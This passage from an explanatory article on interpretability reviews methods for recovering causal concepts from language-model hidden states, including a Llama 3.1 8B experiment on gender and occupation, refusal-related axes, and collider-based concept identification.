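If gender and occupation were mixed, changing gender alone would alter both numbers, which the second objective penalises. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, only the order and scale of the concepts remain undetermined. But the objective requires only some pair of examples that differ in this way. If concepts vary continuously and the classes are broad, a step along a mixed direction can also lead from one class to another, so the objective alone may not always separate the concepts.

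It did separate them in the experiments, which used real biographies and hidden states but simulated the behaviour to follow the four classes. The table shows how well each method separated gender from occupation in Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| First objective, plus reconstructing the input | 0.05 |
| Both objectives | 0.86 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two features that best predict the class | 0.49 |
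| Sparse autoencoder, best feature for each known concept | 0.76 |

The autoencoder scores are the highest from any layer. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the autoencoders weren't trained to predict these classes. The researchers also chose the behaviour themselves, which guaranteed that their key assumption held.

Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to real behaviour by grouping prompts according to how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to refuse them. The prompts were harmful, harmless, or harmless but similar in subject to harmful ones. The three kinds separated along two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no known concepts to compare the axes with, and they acknowledge that their assumption is hard to verify. Changing a prompt's position along one axis, mapping the change back to the hidden state, and seeing whether refusals change as predicted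 would be a partial check. They leave steering the model in this way to future work.

### Letting the graph do more of the work

None of these theorems uses a known graph between concepts to tell the concepts apart. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by assuming that the unknown graph is simple. In its model, a high-level concept such as "bicycle" is the common effect of lower-level ones such as wheels, a frame and handlebars. Pictures of bicycles show only arrangements of parts that produce the concept, so looking only at these pictures conditions on a collider and makes the parts dependent.

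If the connections between levels are sparse enough and certain other conditions hold, the data provably determine each latent variable up to an invertible change of scale. For text, the corresponding assumption is that discrete concepts use as few states as possible. Both assumptions come from the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that fits. Finding a simple graph that fits the data doesn't show that the true graph is simple, because a denser graph can fit equally well.

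*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) also models relations between concepts, including how earlier concepts in a text influence later ones. On synthetic data as large as a real model's hidden states, the method recovered the relations that generated the data. On hidden states from real models, it found patterns that made sense to people, but there were no known true relations to compare them with.

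These methods recover variables without names. To tell which one is the season, researchers would still have to compare the recovered graph with one that people drew, and parts of the two graphs that are Markov equivalent or symmetrical could match in more than one way.
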